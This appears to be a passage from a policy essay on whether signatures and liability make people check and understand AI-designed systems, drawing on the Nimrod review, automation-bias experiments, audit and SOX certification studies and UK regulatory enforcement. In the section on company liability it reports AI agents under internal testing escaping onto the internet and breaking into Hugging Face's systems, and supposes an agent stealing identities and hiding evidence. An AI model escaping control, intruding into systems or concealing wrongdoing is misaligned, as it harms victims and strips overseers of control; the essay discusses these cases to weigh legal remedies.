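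Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of the Nimrod's, the MOD's project team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The executive summary, which appears in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each of them handled it:

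| Organisation | What it did | What it knew or had read |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Gave the impression in 2004 that its work was complete and ready for approval | It had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this |
| QinetiQ | Signed off BAE's work | None of BAE's reports |
| MOD project team | Signed off BAE's work, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable" | BAE's reports, but not carefully |

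The hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was one of those BAE had left open and unclassified, so anyone who looked it up would have seen that its assessment was unfinished. One QinetiQ manager either signed off BAE's reports or approved the signing without reading them, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

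Under an MOD procedure for safety cases, a signature could mean very little. Someone who agreed to a report accepted that it fairly represented the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so a signer who knew less was promising less. The same is true of the American officers who certify accounts to the best of their knowledge.

BAE responded to the review by saying that nobody would ever determine the cause of the accident for certain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt is reasonable because most of the wreckage had disappeared, but British and American air safety investigators supported the main findings, and the approvals were empty regardless of what started the fire.

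The Nimrod case is good evidence that several organisations can sign for a document none of them has properly examined, but weaker evidence that personal liability causes this. Haddon-Cave blamed cost-cutting at the MOD, which wanted to save 20% in five years, and a general belief that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. The signers seem to have worried too little about being held responsible for their work, so a defender of sign-off could use the case to argue for more liability.

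It also gives limited support to Green's claim about ability. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent, careful work would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss, so the signers could have done the job. But he does support Green's point about false comfort, because he said safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because people relied on them.

The review criticised ten people: three at BAE, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics who had overseen the cuts. Elish's argument would instead predict that the blame would fall on the people nearest the accident. Haddon-Cave had two years to investigate, and he later warned against simply blaming "the guy with the screwdriver".

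### Duty holders

Haddon-Cave wanted clearer personal responsibility, not less reliance on signatures, even though he had exposed several worthless ones. In another speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said that the MOD's rules and committees had become so complicated that it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which aimed to clarify responsibility or simplify procedures. It set up a Military Aviation Authority, and the armed forces began to appoint "duty holders", named officers who are personally answerable for the risk to life from the flying they command.

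Haddon-Cave also proposed making safety cases shorter. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming safety. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. A duty holder is more likely to understand the risks from a short document by her own mechanics than from a thick report by a contractor.

The reform suggests that the conditions around a signature matter a great deal, but it doesn't prove that named responsibility works. RAF staff filed 10 error reports under the old system in 2008, and more than 1,000 under a new one in the year after the review. Such reports are how a duty holder finds out what is wrong. But new forms, training and the shock of the disaster could all have contributed to the increase.

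Some of the problems that sceptics describe also persisted. At RAF Waddington, the station commander became the duty holder for aviation risks but had little control over who filled the key safety posts. Some staff complained that checking and paperwork were taking people away from maintenance. Others doubted that senior officers understood in any depth the safety documents they signed. Duty holders command the flying and can act on what they hear, so their example refutes the claim that naming people can only produce scapegoats, but not the claim that liability produces paperwork.

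### Making the company pay

Many people who distrust personal signatures would instead hold the company liable, because it chose the system, profits from it and cannot easily claim to be powerless. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that AI developers face strict liability for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were.

Weil thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider both questions because it pays for the harm even if it followed those practices.

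He also helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases in which nobody else is at fault. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims might be unable to identify any precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would still have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

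Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, wants a criminal offence as well. His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the repairs rather than sue. No crime squarely fitted the attack, because an AI is not a legal person and corporate criminal law generally requires a human with a guilty mind.

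The offence Slabe proposes would require prosecutors to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. He took this structure from a 2023 British law on companies that fail to prevent fraud. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme, which damages would not achieve. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would condemn careful laboratories along with careless ones.

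Slabe's scheme, like the reversed burden of proof that the Treasury abandoned for British bank managers, would give the company some reason to understand its systems. But the defence would depend heavily on records, so companies could pay for paperwork to protect themselves, just as signers might under personal liability. Weil's proposal avoids this problem because no record of care would reduce what the company owes.

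### Why a liable company might still not understand its systems

Suppose a fault in the bank's payment system has a 10% chance of costing other people £50 million, an expected loss of £5 million. Extra testing would cost £1 million and cut the chance to 2%. Having engineers study the whole design would cost £3 million and cut it to 1%. Under strict liability, the bank would choose the tests, which save £4 million for £1 million. It would then have no financial reason to spend another £3 million on understanding the design, because the remaining expected loss is only £1 million and the bank could insure against it.

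Supporters of company liability may consider this the right result. They want to reduce harm, and they see understanding as one way to do that, alongside testing, safer designs and keeping the AI away from dangerous tasks. A company usually knows better than a legislator which of these works best for its own system. Weil lists interpretability research, which aims to explain what happens inside AI models, among the precautions a company might choose. If understanding prevented more harm per pound than testing, a liable company would pay for it. Insurers could add to the pressure. Htin points out that they see accidents across many firms and can charge more to those that skip worthwhile precautions.

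Htin prefers a negligence standard, partly because he fears strict liability would burden innovation and threaten open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with their models. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its developers expect, they will still have strong reasons to build it even if they must pay for the damage it causes.

The calculation also holds only if the company can pay. A start-up worth £20 million loses no more from a £2 billion disaster than from a £20 million one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance, which Weil mentions as a possible part of a federal law, would help up to the limit of the policy. The bank's estimate that testing leaves only a 2% chance of failure may also be wrong if nobody has studied the design, because the tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

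Company liability also does nothing about a loss of understanding that has not yet hurt anyone. If every bank gradually stopped employing people who could explain its payment systems, and the systems kept working, there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit and no harm to prosecute. Someone who cares only about the damage that systems do could accept that, but keeping people able to repair or replace what AI has built would require a rule that applies before anything goes wrong.

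## Does signing make people check?

Suppose two engineers each have a week to review the bank's AI-written payment system, and only one of them must sign for it. Defenders of sign-off expect the signer to review it more carefully, while sceptics expect her to do much the same work as her colleague but keep better records. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested parts of this disagreement, mostly on tasks much simpler than reviewing a design.

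The signer might spend more hours on the system than her colleague and find no more faults. Or she might find more faults by running more tests, but still be unable to explain how the system works. Researchers therefore need to measure effort, faults found and understanding separately, but most have measured only the first two.

### How people check when nobody holds them to account

People often accept a machine's mistakes even when they have the right answer in front of them. In a study for NASA that Skitka described in *Automation*, 80 students did a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the computer could be wrong but said the other instruments never were.

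The computer failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The computer also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overall, though, students with the computer did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. A company could therefore see its results improve after introducing such a machine while its staff became much worse at catching the machine's errors.

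Professionals behave similarly. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people checking facts online put in less effort when an AI was confident. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. So a signer could check too little and still reject good advice.

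Neither experiment varied whether people had to answer for their decisions, but both show that people have room to improve, which is necessary for a signature to help.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability directly in a study published in 2000, using a similar simulated flying task. They told some students that they would have to justify all or part of their performance afterwards. Students who had to justify their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions, but those who had to justify their speed or how well they tracked a moving target showed no such improvement.

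If a release manager has 40 AI-written changes to approve by five o'clock and her employer seldom asks about faults, she is in practice accountable for speed, whatever the wording of the form she signs.

Accountability was unusually likely to work on the students, because they knew that somebody would question them within hours. A signer may expect questions only after a failure, which could be years away or never come. The students were also not professionals. In a similar experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

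Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back through the results, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. The experimenter's instruction may have added little because all the pilots already knew they answered for their passengers' lives. If so, a signing requirement might change programmers' behaviour more than licensed engineers', because programmers have seldom had to sign for anything.

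A small experiment on friendly fire found more benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were held accountable. With only about 13 students in each of the four groups, a few unusually careful people could have produced that difference.

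### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and people should not know what it wants to hear. The audience should also ask more about how they reached the decision than about whether it turned out well.

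Many sign-offs come after people have committed themselves, when being held accountable tends to make them look for arguments that they were right. Carlos Abarca gave TSB's board his written attestation five days after the bank had given up its fallback, when finding a serious problem would have been very awkward. The British regime had made him answerable for the move long before that, which is an advantage of assigning responsibility for an area instead of asking for a signature at the end.

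Holding people accountable for their reasoning, which psychologists call process accountability, can also make it easier for them to stop a troubled project than holding them accountable for results. Someone judged only on the outcome may keep spending on the project, because only a late success can save her. If she is judged on her reasoning, she can defend a decision to stop. The British test of reasonable steps applies process accountability, as did the Missouri court when it said the Hyatt engineers' offence would have been the same if the walkways had stayed up.

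Later research suggests the advantage is less general. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgement when each clue added its own amount to the answer, but the advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another.

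Many design faults are of that second kind. The bank's double payments, for example, come from two features that are each harmless alone. A reviewer who can justify her verdict on each part could still miss such a fault, although estimating a quantity from clues is very different from reading code.

Outcome accountability can also work better when people get regular feedback. In a long forecasting tournament, people who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than people who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. People who answered for both also made more accurate forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, so they can learn from their mistakes. Someone who signs off on a payment system may wait years for its first long outage, and until then a careless review has the same result as a careful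 one.

The effect of accountability also depends on who people answer to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff of several advertising agencies reviewed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information their audience would accept, even when it was not the most accurate. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, likewise criticise the experimental research for neglecting the relationships between the people involved. If a manager at the bank expects a lawyer to judge her by her files, process accountability may lead her to produce excellent files without understanding the system. She has more reason to find out what happens after 24 hours if an engineer is going to ask her about it.

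### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers have recently varied the pressure on people who use AI, but usually with money or embarrassment rather than a legal duty. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each worker answered, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them.

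Some workers received a fixed payment. Others could lose part of a bonus for each mistake, 80 cents on half of the reviews and 10 cents on the rest. When 80 cents was at stake, workers spent longer considering the AI's advice, and they switched to correct AI answers more often than workers on fixed pay did. But they were no better than those workers at resisting incorrect answers, and they were worse at it when only 10 cents was at stake.

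None of this made the workers more accurate. They got 48% of answers right on fixed pay and 49% with the penalties, about what they would have got by guessing. They presumably could not tell a fake review from a genuine one, even when they took more care. The researchers also analysed only 85 of the 161 people they recruited, after removing poor data, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

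*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the effect of the wording above a signature. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Before starting, some read that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest only general information. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' details more thoroughly, and people who checked more also chose better applicants. Telling people they were responsible had no such effect, which surprised the researchers.

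The participants faced no questioning or punishment, so the experiment does not test the effect of liability. It does suggest that a sentence such as "I accept responsibility for this release" achieves little by itself. A form that listed the last five faults found in the AI's work might achieve more.

Pressure can also make people use AI less well. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and could then switch to an AI's suggestion. At the end, everyone had a short video call to find out whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Half knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

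The people in this half switched less often, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They seem to have given up correct answers, and some chance of the bonus, to avoid looking dependent on a machine in front of a stranger. A signer who must show independent judgement might likewise reject a few of the AI's sound proposals each month because a file with no rejections would look bad. Regulators would do better to ask signers why they accepted a design than to count how often they overruled the AI.

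Conversely, people can check less when their employer gives them someone else to hold responsible. In one experiment, 1,261 managers received the same documents, which contained deliberate errors. Each was told that an "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced them. About 23% of the managers worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In that group, managers told "AI employee" caught 16% fewer errors than those told "AI tool", made 44% more requests for further review, and placed more of the responsibility on the AI. The label had little effect on the other managers, so the finding depends on a subgroup of roughly 290 people, but it fits the basic argument for sign-off, which is that people check less when they feel the work is someone else's.

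### When audit partners had to sign their own names

The best evidence on real signatures comes from auditing. British engagement partners, the senior accountants who lead company audits, used to sign audit reports in their firm's name. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, the law required them to sign in their own names. In a 2013 study, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared British audits before and after the change, using companies from other countries to account for trends unrelated to signatures.

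They found that companies reported less profit that was hard to explain from their cash and ordinary business. Such profit often indicates manipulation. Fewer companies only just met an earnings target. Auditors qualified their approval of the accounts more often, and investors' reactions suggested that they found the profit figures more informative. Audits also became more expensive.

The higher fees could mean that partners did more work, or that they charged more for the personal risk of signing. The other changes suggest that at least some of the money paid for better audits. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. The same law made it a crime for auditors to knowingly or recklessly include misleading statements in certain parts of a report. So the study doesn't show that the signature caused the whole improvement.

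The United States chose a weaker rule. Since early 2017, audit firms have had to name the engagement partner on a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. In a 2019 study, Lauren Cunningham and her co-authors compared changes in audit quality and price at companies whose auditors had newly named a partner with changes at several groups of companies that the rule did not affect in the same way. They found little evidence that the rule had affected either.

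The results may differ because signing makes a partner stop and think about what she is vouching for, whereas an office assistant can fill in the American form. The British signature is also on the report itself, where the client's directors and shareholders see it, while an American investor has to look up the form. Or American partners may already have been careful because they worked under the threat of shareholder lawsuits, so naming them changed little.

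Legal liability is a less likely explanation than it first appears, because under British law a partner takes on no additional civil liability by being named as the signing auditor. If the signature did improve audits, it may have done so mainly through reputation or the new criminal offence. The two studies also covered different years and used different comparison groups, and two countries are too few to establish which explanation is right.

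An audit partner is a useful model for the signer of an AI-designed system because she vouches for work she did not produce. But she has a trained team, and she can check the work against accounting rules and bank statements. The researchers could judge her only by the resulting accounts, so they learned nothing about how well she understood the client's business.

### How investors reacted to officer certifications

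In June 2002, a month before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Most had to do so by 14 August. Economists saw an opportunity to measure whether investors valued the oaths. If investors had doubted a company's accounts, its share price should have risen when its chief executive swore to them.

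Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem examined 688 of the companies and found no significant change in share prices, trading volume or volatility. They also found no significant fall in share price at companies that failed to certify. Haslem's explanation was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad", according to Yeager in *FSU researcher*. The companies that did not certify were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems.

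Banks seem to have been an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified on time. Hirtle estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1%. The effect on the day of certification was significant only for banks that certified at least five days early, perhaps because the first oaths reassured investors about the rest. The effect was larger for banks whose assets are hard for outsiders to value. Over the following year, analysts also disagreed less about the future earnings of banks that had certified.

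Griffin (2003) objected to Bhattacharya's method in a letter to the SEC, sent with a study he had written with David Lont. Bhattacharya's team compared price movements on certification days with an average that included those same days, which makes an effect harder to detect. The team also did not account for companies that announced their earnings at about the same time. Using other methods, Griffin and Lont found that prices moved more than usual around the dates of the order, the act and the certifications. Griffin thought investors were uncertain what the new rules would cost.

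None of these studies measures how carefully officers checked the accounts before signing. One chief executive might question her staff for three weeks, while another signs without reading the accounts. Both file the wording that the SEC prescribed, so investors see identical statements. A company's share price could rise because investors believed an officer who swore to the accounts without checking them, or stay the same after a thorough check that confirmed what investors had assumed.

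Griffin and Lont mention more direct evidence about checking. The first certifications did not lead to a wave of corrected accounts, although one might have expected officers to find more mistakes if they had begun to examine their books. But the accounts may have been mostly right, or officers may have quietly fixed problems in the next quarter's report. Companies also had trouble with the paperwork. Of 631 that filed by the August deadline, only 334 had clearly met the SEC's requirements by the end of the following day.

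### When a colleague's signature discourages a report

A signature can also affect people who do not sign. Sub-certification, in which lower-level employees vouch for their part of the accounts, could make their subordinates less willing to speak up. Researchers tested this with a scenario in which a superior commits fraud. In one version, the superior has signed a statement that there was no fraud. People who read that version felt less personal responsibility for reporting the fraud and were less inclined to do so. It made no difference whether the fraud was discovered before or after the company had sent its accounts to the SEC.

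Participants apparently felt that the signature made the fraud the superior's problem. They may also have thought that someone willing to sign a false statement would be dangerous to accuse. The experiment measured what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud, whereas real employees have jobs to lose and sometimes rewards to gain.

If the effect is real, it could be harmful with AI-designed systems, because the person who notices a fault is often not the one who signs. A junior engineer might see that the payment system discards its numbers after a day and assume that the chief operations officer knew this when she approved it. A bank could reduce the risk by asking the engineer what worries her and recording her answer before anyone signs.

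### What British bankers told their regulator

The Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation of the senior managers regime in December 2020. Nearly all the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. The respondents knew their own firms well, but they were describing themselves to their regulator, and few senior managers would tell it that they had carried on as before. The survey is better evidence that firms had accepted the regime than that managers had begun to check more.

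An earlier, less favourable review by the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2019 that banks had generally taken the regime seriously, but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, so managers did not always know what they were accountable for.

Measured behaviour would be more convincing. The regime covered banks from March 2016 and most other financial firms from December 2019. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups fixed known weaknesses in their computer systems between those dates, or how often their services failed. If banks improved and the others did not, the regime would be a plausible cause, though banks were also under pressure from other new rules after 2008. TSB, a prominent bank, had not improved enough two years after the regime began, when its move to a new platform failed despite having a named manager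 responsible for it.

### Effort, errors and understanding

There is fairly good evidence that accountability increases effort when people expect somebody to ask about the quality of their work. In laboratory studies, people checked more or took longer, and the higher fees of British auditors are less direct evidence. Just telling people they are responsible does not seem to be enough, and professionals who already feel responsible may not respond to another reminder.

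Extra effort does not reliably reduce errors. Skitka's students and probably the British auditors made fewer, the hotel reviewers made about as many as before, and the people who had to discuss their use of AI made more. The results may differ because effort could achieve more in some tasks than in others. The students could catch every mistake by looking at instruments that were always right, and auditors can compare the accounts with outside records, but the hotel reviewers had nothing to check their guesses against. Someone who signs for an AI-designed system is somewhere in between, because she can simulate an outage and see what happens, but only if she thinks of testing for it.

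There is hardly any evidence on whether signing improves understanding. Nobody asked the students how the automated aid worked, or tested whether audit partners could explain their clients' businesses better after 2009. Most of the laboratory tasks contained no design to understand. It is reasonable to guess that a reviewer who spends longer on a system learns more about it, but she could spend all the extra time running tests. Nobody has properly tested the sceptics' prediction that she will spend it on documents, either.

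### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would give professional engineers a real AI-designed system and measure all three. It could build on the idea of planting 20 faults in the bank's payment system. Some would show up in ordinary tests, while others would need two harmless-looking features to interact. Each engineer has two days to review the system for a fee of $2,000, and a lottery decides the conditions:

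| Group | What the engineer signs | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Nothing | The engineer receives the full fee |
| Signed | A named approval, with any reservations | The engineer receives the full fee |
| Signed, with a penalty for faults | The same approval | The engineer loses $100 for each planted fault missed |
| Signed, with questioning | The same approval | Another engineer asks why the system is built as it is, and poor answers cost up to $2,000 |

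The researchers would measure effort by the hours spent, the tests written and the parts of the code opened. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes similar measures for people who work with AI, including how often they correct planted errors and what evidence they consult. To score error detection, the researchers would count the faults found and deduct points for false alarms, so that engineers could not score well by objecting to everything. To measure understanding, they would take the code away and ask the engineers in all four groups to predict what the system would do in new situations, such as a 30-hour outage. Examiners would mark the answers without knowing which group each engineer belonged to.

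If the second group did no better than the first, a signature without consequences would be worthless for making people check. If the penalty led engineers to find more faults but not to predict the system's behaviour any better, liability would be producing control understanding at most. A clear gain in understanding in the fourth group would help defenders of sign-off the most, because engineering boards already have the power to question signers in that way.

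The experiment would be affordable, with at most $512,000 in fees for 256 engineers. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16σ²/δ² people for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ, where σ is the typical spread between individuals and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If engineers typically differ by four faults and a difference of two matters, each of the four groups needs 16 × 4² / 2² = 64 people. Detecting a difference of one fault would take four times as many people.

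*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) registers a trial with part of this design. The first experiment, with about 400 people, varies whether the participant or a separate team is accountable for an AI's errors. The second, of the same size, separates the effects of being blamed, being monitored and being able to challenge the AI. The results could show which part of accountability changes behaviour. But the participants forecast product demand from two numbers, so the trial will not show whether accountability helps people understand a design better.

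Losing $2,000 is also a much milder penalty than losing a licence, and two days of review cannot reproduce years of routine approvals. A bank could study those conditions with its own staff. For the first year, in only half of its departments, it would pick one in ten sign-offs at random and question the signer the following week. Engineers who did not know which department a system came from could then plant faults in copies of the systems and compare how many each half found. They could also test which signers could still explain what they had approved.

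## Is the liability enforced, and against whom?

Engineers who can lose part of a fee in an experiment know the penalty will come within days. Real signers face much worse penalties under the law, but only if an authority discovers the fault, brings a case and wins it. A finance chief who has signed quarterly certifications for ten years without hearing of anyone punished for a careless one may reasonably stop worrying.

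### The officers who certify false accounts

The trial of Richard Scrushy was the first criminal test of the American certifications. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 counts despite their testimony about what he knew. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

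The SEC can bring civil cases, which are easier to win, but seldom does so over a certification alone. Within five years of the act, Zito found the agency reluctant to pursue false certifications unless there was also fraud or a serious accounting irregularity. The pattern has lasted. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions alleging a false certification, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*, in which the securities lawyer Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg summarise their research. That averages fewer than five a year, while the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024.

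The SEC has never brought a case based only on an officer's negligence in certifying, and seems to have brought just one based only on a knowingly false certification. It usually adds a certification charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. The Steinbergs think the rule covers negligence and call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice. The agency may also doubt that it would win a negligence case, since one judge in *SEC v. Jensen* would have required at least recklessness.

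Most of the officers the SEC pursues run small companies. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement against the leaders of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". A more typical case is Kiromic, a small biotechnology company, whose former chief executive and finance chief agreed to pay $125,000 and $20,000 respectively (Posner, *Rule 13a-14*). The company paid no penalty because it had reported itself and cooperated. In another case, the SEC alleged that the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a small computer equipment firm, had certified that they had evaluated the company's controls when they had not (Mondaq, 2014). The clause on controls makes such a certification punishable.

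Small companies may have worse controls and more false reports, but their officers are also easier to catch. The finance chief of a company with 30 employees can hardly claim that bad news never reached her, whereas one at a company with five layers of sub-certification can produce a file of signed assurances from her subordinates. If the SEC enforced a certification for AI-designed systems in the same way, it would mostly act against the leaders of small software firms, not those of the large firms whose systems affect the most people.

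One penalty does not require proof of what an officer knew. According to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Holds SOX Gives SEC Power*, the appeals court in *Jensen* confirmed that chief executives and finance chiefs can be made to repay bonuses and profits from selling shares after company misconduct, even if they took no part in it. This gives officers a reason to find out what their staff are doing, though the penalty can take only money they made while the accounts were wrong.

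### Senior managers and the FCA

The FCA and the PRA jointly imposed the first sanction on a senior manager, so people count it twice when they add the two regulators' cases together, as they often do. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. He kept his job for another three years. The FCA later fined him again and banned him from senior posts for misleading it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

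Few of the FCA's other investigations have ended in a penalty. Its replies to freedom-of-information requests cover only investigations into senior managers, while its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) covers everyone subject to the conduct rules, including junior staff. The first row below comes from an FCA reply (2020), the second from figures in Herbert Smith Freehills' *Has The FCA Made Individual Responsibility In Banking A Reality?* (2022), and the third from a later FCA reply. The periods overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total.

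| Period | People covered | Investigations | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | Senior managers | 34 opened | 1 fine, 1 penalty under appeal, 21 cases still open |
| March 2016 to March 2022 | Senior managers | 24 closed | 2 fines or public censures, 1 ban, 1 undertaking, 20 without formal action |
| January 2022 to October 2024 | Senior managers | 30 closed | 2 fines or public censures, 28 without formal action |
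| March 2016 to July 2025 | All staff under the conduct rules | 98 opened | 8 fines, 6 of them with bans, 22 cases still open |

The last row leaves out penalties that the FCA had decided on but that could still be appealed. The FCA had also sanctioned individuals 26 times since 2022 under the rules that came before the regime. So it was punishing people more often than the table suggests, though mostly for things they had done years earlier.

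A senior manager is very unlikely to be under investigation at any given time. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation* put the chance at about 0.02%, or one post in 5,000, after the regime expanded to some 48,000 more firms at the end of 2019. Many of those firms are very small, so the average probably understates the risk at a large bank.

Most of the cases are also not about failing to understand or control a system. Of the 23 senior managers under investigation in late 2024, the FCA listed seven under honesty, integrity and reputation, but only three under senior manager failings and three under systems and controls. According to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, a more recent case against the chief executive of BancTrust concerns what he failed to disclose to the regulator, and he has taken it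 to the tribunal. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) observed that in March 2026 the industry was still waiting for a really instructive case on the managers' statutory duty. A manager can therefore learn little from the FCA's past cases about how much she must understand about her bank's AI.

The pace has picked up since. The FCA opened investigations into seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025, up from one in the previous ten months. Their job titles suggest that they work at smaller firms, according to Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange*, which would match the American pattern. In 2025/26, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million, according to its *Enforcement data*, but they include insider dealers and fraudsters as well as managers. Some of the cases add little to what courts had already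 decided. Of eight people the FCA acted against in the summer of 2026, several already had a criminal conviction or a damning court judgment against them, and it banned one of them six years after a court had disqualified him as a director, according to Global Relay's *Why the City’s enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency*.

### The PRA's shorter list

The PRA has brought fewer cases, but they bear more directly on what a signer should have asked. It fined Carlos Abarca for relying too readily on a supplier. In January 2024, it fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808, partly for not taking reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of Bank Fined* counts this as only the third time in almost eight years that either regulator had punished a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second case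 about reasonable steps.

A year later, the PRA fined Jay Hambro, a non-executive director of the same bank, £72,000. Wyelands had received £10 million of new capital that came indirectly from a loan the bank itself had made, so the capital provided less protection against losses than it appeared to. Hambro had not made the inquiries he should have about the source of the money, according to the Bank of England's *PRA takes action against a former Notified Non-Executive Director of Wyelands Bank* (2025). The bank, which was winding down, received a public censure rather than a fine. The PRA can evidently punish someone for failing to ask questions, as a sign-off on an AI-designed system would require. But three such fines in a decade are too few to make every manager in the country ask them.

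### Engineers who sealed what they had not supervised

Unlike both, American engineering boards will punish an engineer over a design that has hurt nobody, as Missouri's board tried to do to Bruce Bird. They also pursue people the SEC would consider far too unimportant, such as an engineer in Florida who designs fire alarms. Because the penalty applies to the engineer's licence, it is as severe for someone at a large firm as for someone who works alone.

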